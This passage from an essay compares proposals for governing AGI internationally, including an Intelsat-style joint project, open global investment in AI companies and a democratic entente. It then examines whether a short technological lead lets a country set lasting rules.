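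Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. A non-member that did the same would get equity, cheap but restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade. To stop the United States from seizing the project, each founder's leaders would have access to off-switches in the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights.

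MacAskill does not think the present lead is enough. He wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is "decisively ahead" and has room to slow down at dangerous moments. He argues that the United States would gain money, talent and secure chip supplies by sharing control. Forethought noted earlier that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. Those allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, though MacAskill concedes that governments today are far from considering such threats.

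### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies and opening their shares to investors everywhere, including governments that compete with the host country. He calls this open global investment. It would rely mostly on existing company law, so governments would not have to design a new institution in a hurry. The host government would still regulate safety, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell their shares.

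The version with several companies requires no particular lead, since it resembles the present situation. In the version with one company, governments would help it gain a big lead by subsidizing it and limiting its competitors' access to chips. Followers would receive dividends, votes and perhaps data centres on their own territory, and they could seize those data centres if the host broke its promises. Courts would enforce the ordinary terms.

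Wide ownership does not guarantee wide control. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000. If a tenth of all shares were special and the rest ordinary, the special shares would carry more than 99 percent of the votes. He would prefer to spread both profits and votes widely. He admits that the poorest people could buy few shares, but argues that a project owned by the American government would exclude about 96 percent of the world's population. The host government might also restrict sales of the best AI for security reasons, and rivals who expected this would probably build their own.

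### The entente

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would secure its supply chain, expand quickly, and deny its adversaries chips and the equipment to make them. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually its adversaries would be better off accepting the same deal than continuing to compete.

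Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace. But supplying uranium gave the United States no leverage over the Soviet Union, which kept building bombs. Amodei's plan requires the coalition to have a clear, if temporary, advantage that it can turn into military strength. This comes close to a decisive strategic advantage, and a nuclear-armed rival might act before the coalition achieved it.

| Proposal | Lead it needs | What followers receive | Who enforces the terms |
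|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | A modest one to start, then a temporary monopoly | Equity, restricted access, trade, security promises | Members, by excluding others from AI trade |
| Open global investment | None in particular with several companies, a big one with a single company | Shares, dividends, some votes | Courts, the host government and other regulators |
| Entente | A clear advantage, with military superiority | A share of AI's benefits | The coalition, through chip controls and military strength |

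### Whether being ahead is enough

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that technologies with many uses make a country richer by spreading gradually across its industries. He therefore gives less weight than many scholars to who invents them first. *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership* (Fang and Zhang, 2025) recounts one of his examples, the chemical industry. Germany led it in the 19th century through breakthroughs in dyes and medicines, but the United States created the discipline of chemical engineering and became the world leader.

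If Ding is right, a lead of a few months in models may matter less than how businesses use them. *Two Loops* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026) contrasts American laboratories' focus on frontier models with China's emphasis on open development and rapid deployment. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper alternative. But Ding thinks China has a limited ability to turn new technologies into standard products across its economy, so his argument may favour the United States.

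MacAskill's plan assumes that AGI would be different from earlier technologies. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) suggest that the first project to reach superintelligence might quickly automate more than 99 percent of the economy, though they call this speculative. If it happened, widespread adoption would closely follow invention.

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argued in 2026 that the race may have no clear winner. Evidence on individual parts of the industry supports him. The United States has the best models and far more private investment, but China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies against dozens of strong Chinese ones, so holding back any one Chinese company would achieve little. A government that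 expects no clear winner has little reason to stop training its own models in return for access to someone else's. MacAskill would encourage China to join, though not as a founder.

### Who leads, and who follows

Fang and Zhang distinguish being ahead from leading, which requires others to accept the leader's rules. Buying or imitating a product does not make someone a follower. Toyota, for example, studied Ford's methods and imported American machinery, then built a better system of its own. On this view, the contest between the United States and China depends largely on which of them other states choose to support.

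Fang and Zhang's point is partly true by definition, since they define leadership as having influence over others. Gruber's concept of go-it-alone power is a stronger reply. Under MacAskill's plan, the members would have that power over a country that would rather train its own models and keep trading. But Fang and Zhang's point still applies, because the leader needs chip suppliers and customers as well as good models.

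The lead also belongs to companies. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a few private firms make many of the main decisions about what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. A government cannot offer other states access to a model that its owner will not sell. Bostrom's plan would leave this arrangement in place, while MacAskill's would hire the companies as contractors. MacAskill and Hadshar add that a government can take control of a company that becomes extremely powerful. Chesterman also stresses that states keep considerable power over markets, infrastructure and the firms.

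### Rules agreed too early

Chesterman recalls a dilemma that the technology writer David Collingridge described in 1980. Regulators can act easily when a technology is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will cause, and by the time they know, acting is harder. Under a literal reading of a 1984 American law against computer misuse, people could go to prison for sharing a password with a spouse.

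MacAskill and Hadshar propose temporary terms, as Intelsat's founders did. Their treaty would require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Temporary terms protect members against mistakes if progress is slow, but if AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the project could dominate the world well before the five years were up. The smaller members would then be asking for new terms from a partner that no longer needed their agreement. The shared off-switches and divided weights are meant to prevent this, so they matter more than the deadline. It would be safer to require renegotiation when the AI reached a specified level of ability, before AGI.

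### What a seven-month lead can buy

A country with a seven-month lead can refer to working models when others are guessing, and its companies usually discover new problems first. This is enough to write a first draft of the rules. The lead can be short, provided the country is still ahead when negotiations begin.

The leader's terms will last only if followers lose something whenever they leave. Suppose that the value of the best available model to a country rises by 6 a year, and that free, open models match the leader's seven months later. A country that refuses the leader's terms is then always 3.5 a year worse off, so it will accept only conditions that are less of a burden than that. If the leader doubled its speed and the open models did not, the loss would reach 7 after seven months, and the leader could ask for twice as much. If the open models caught up, followers would lose nothing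 by leaving except the cost of switching.

The proposals would therefore have to create dependence that outlasts the lead in models. Bostrom's shareholders would keep their dividends and votes for as long as the company was profitable and courts protected their property. MacAskill's non-members would lose the teams and experience needed to train frontier models, so leaving the arrangement would become harder each year. That would make the terms last, but it also gives countries a good reason to refuse them at the start.
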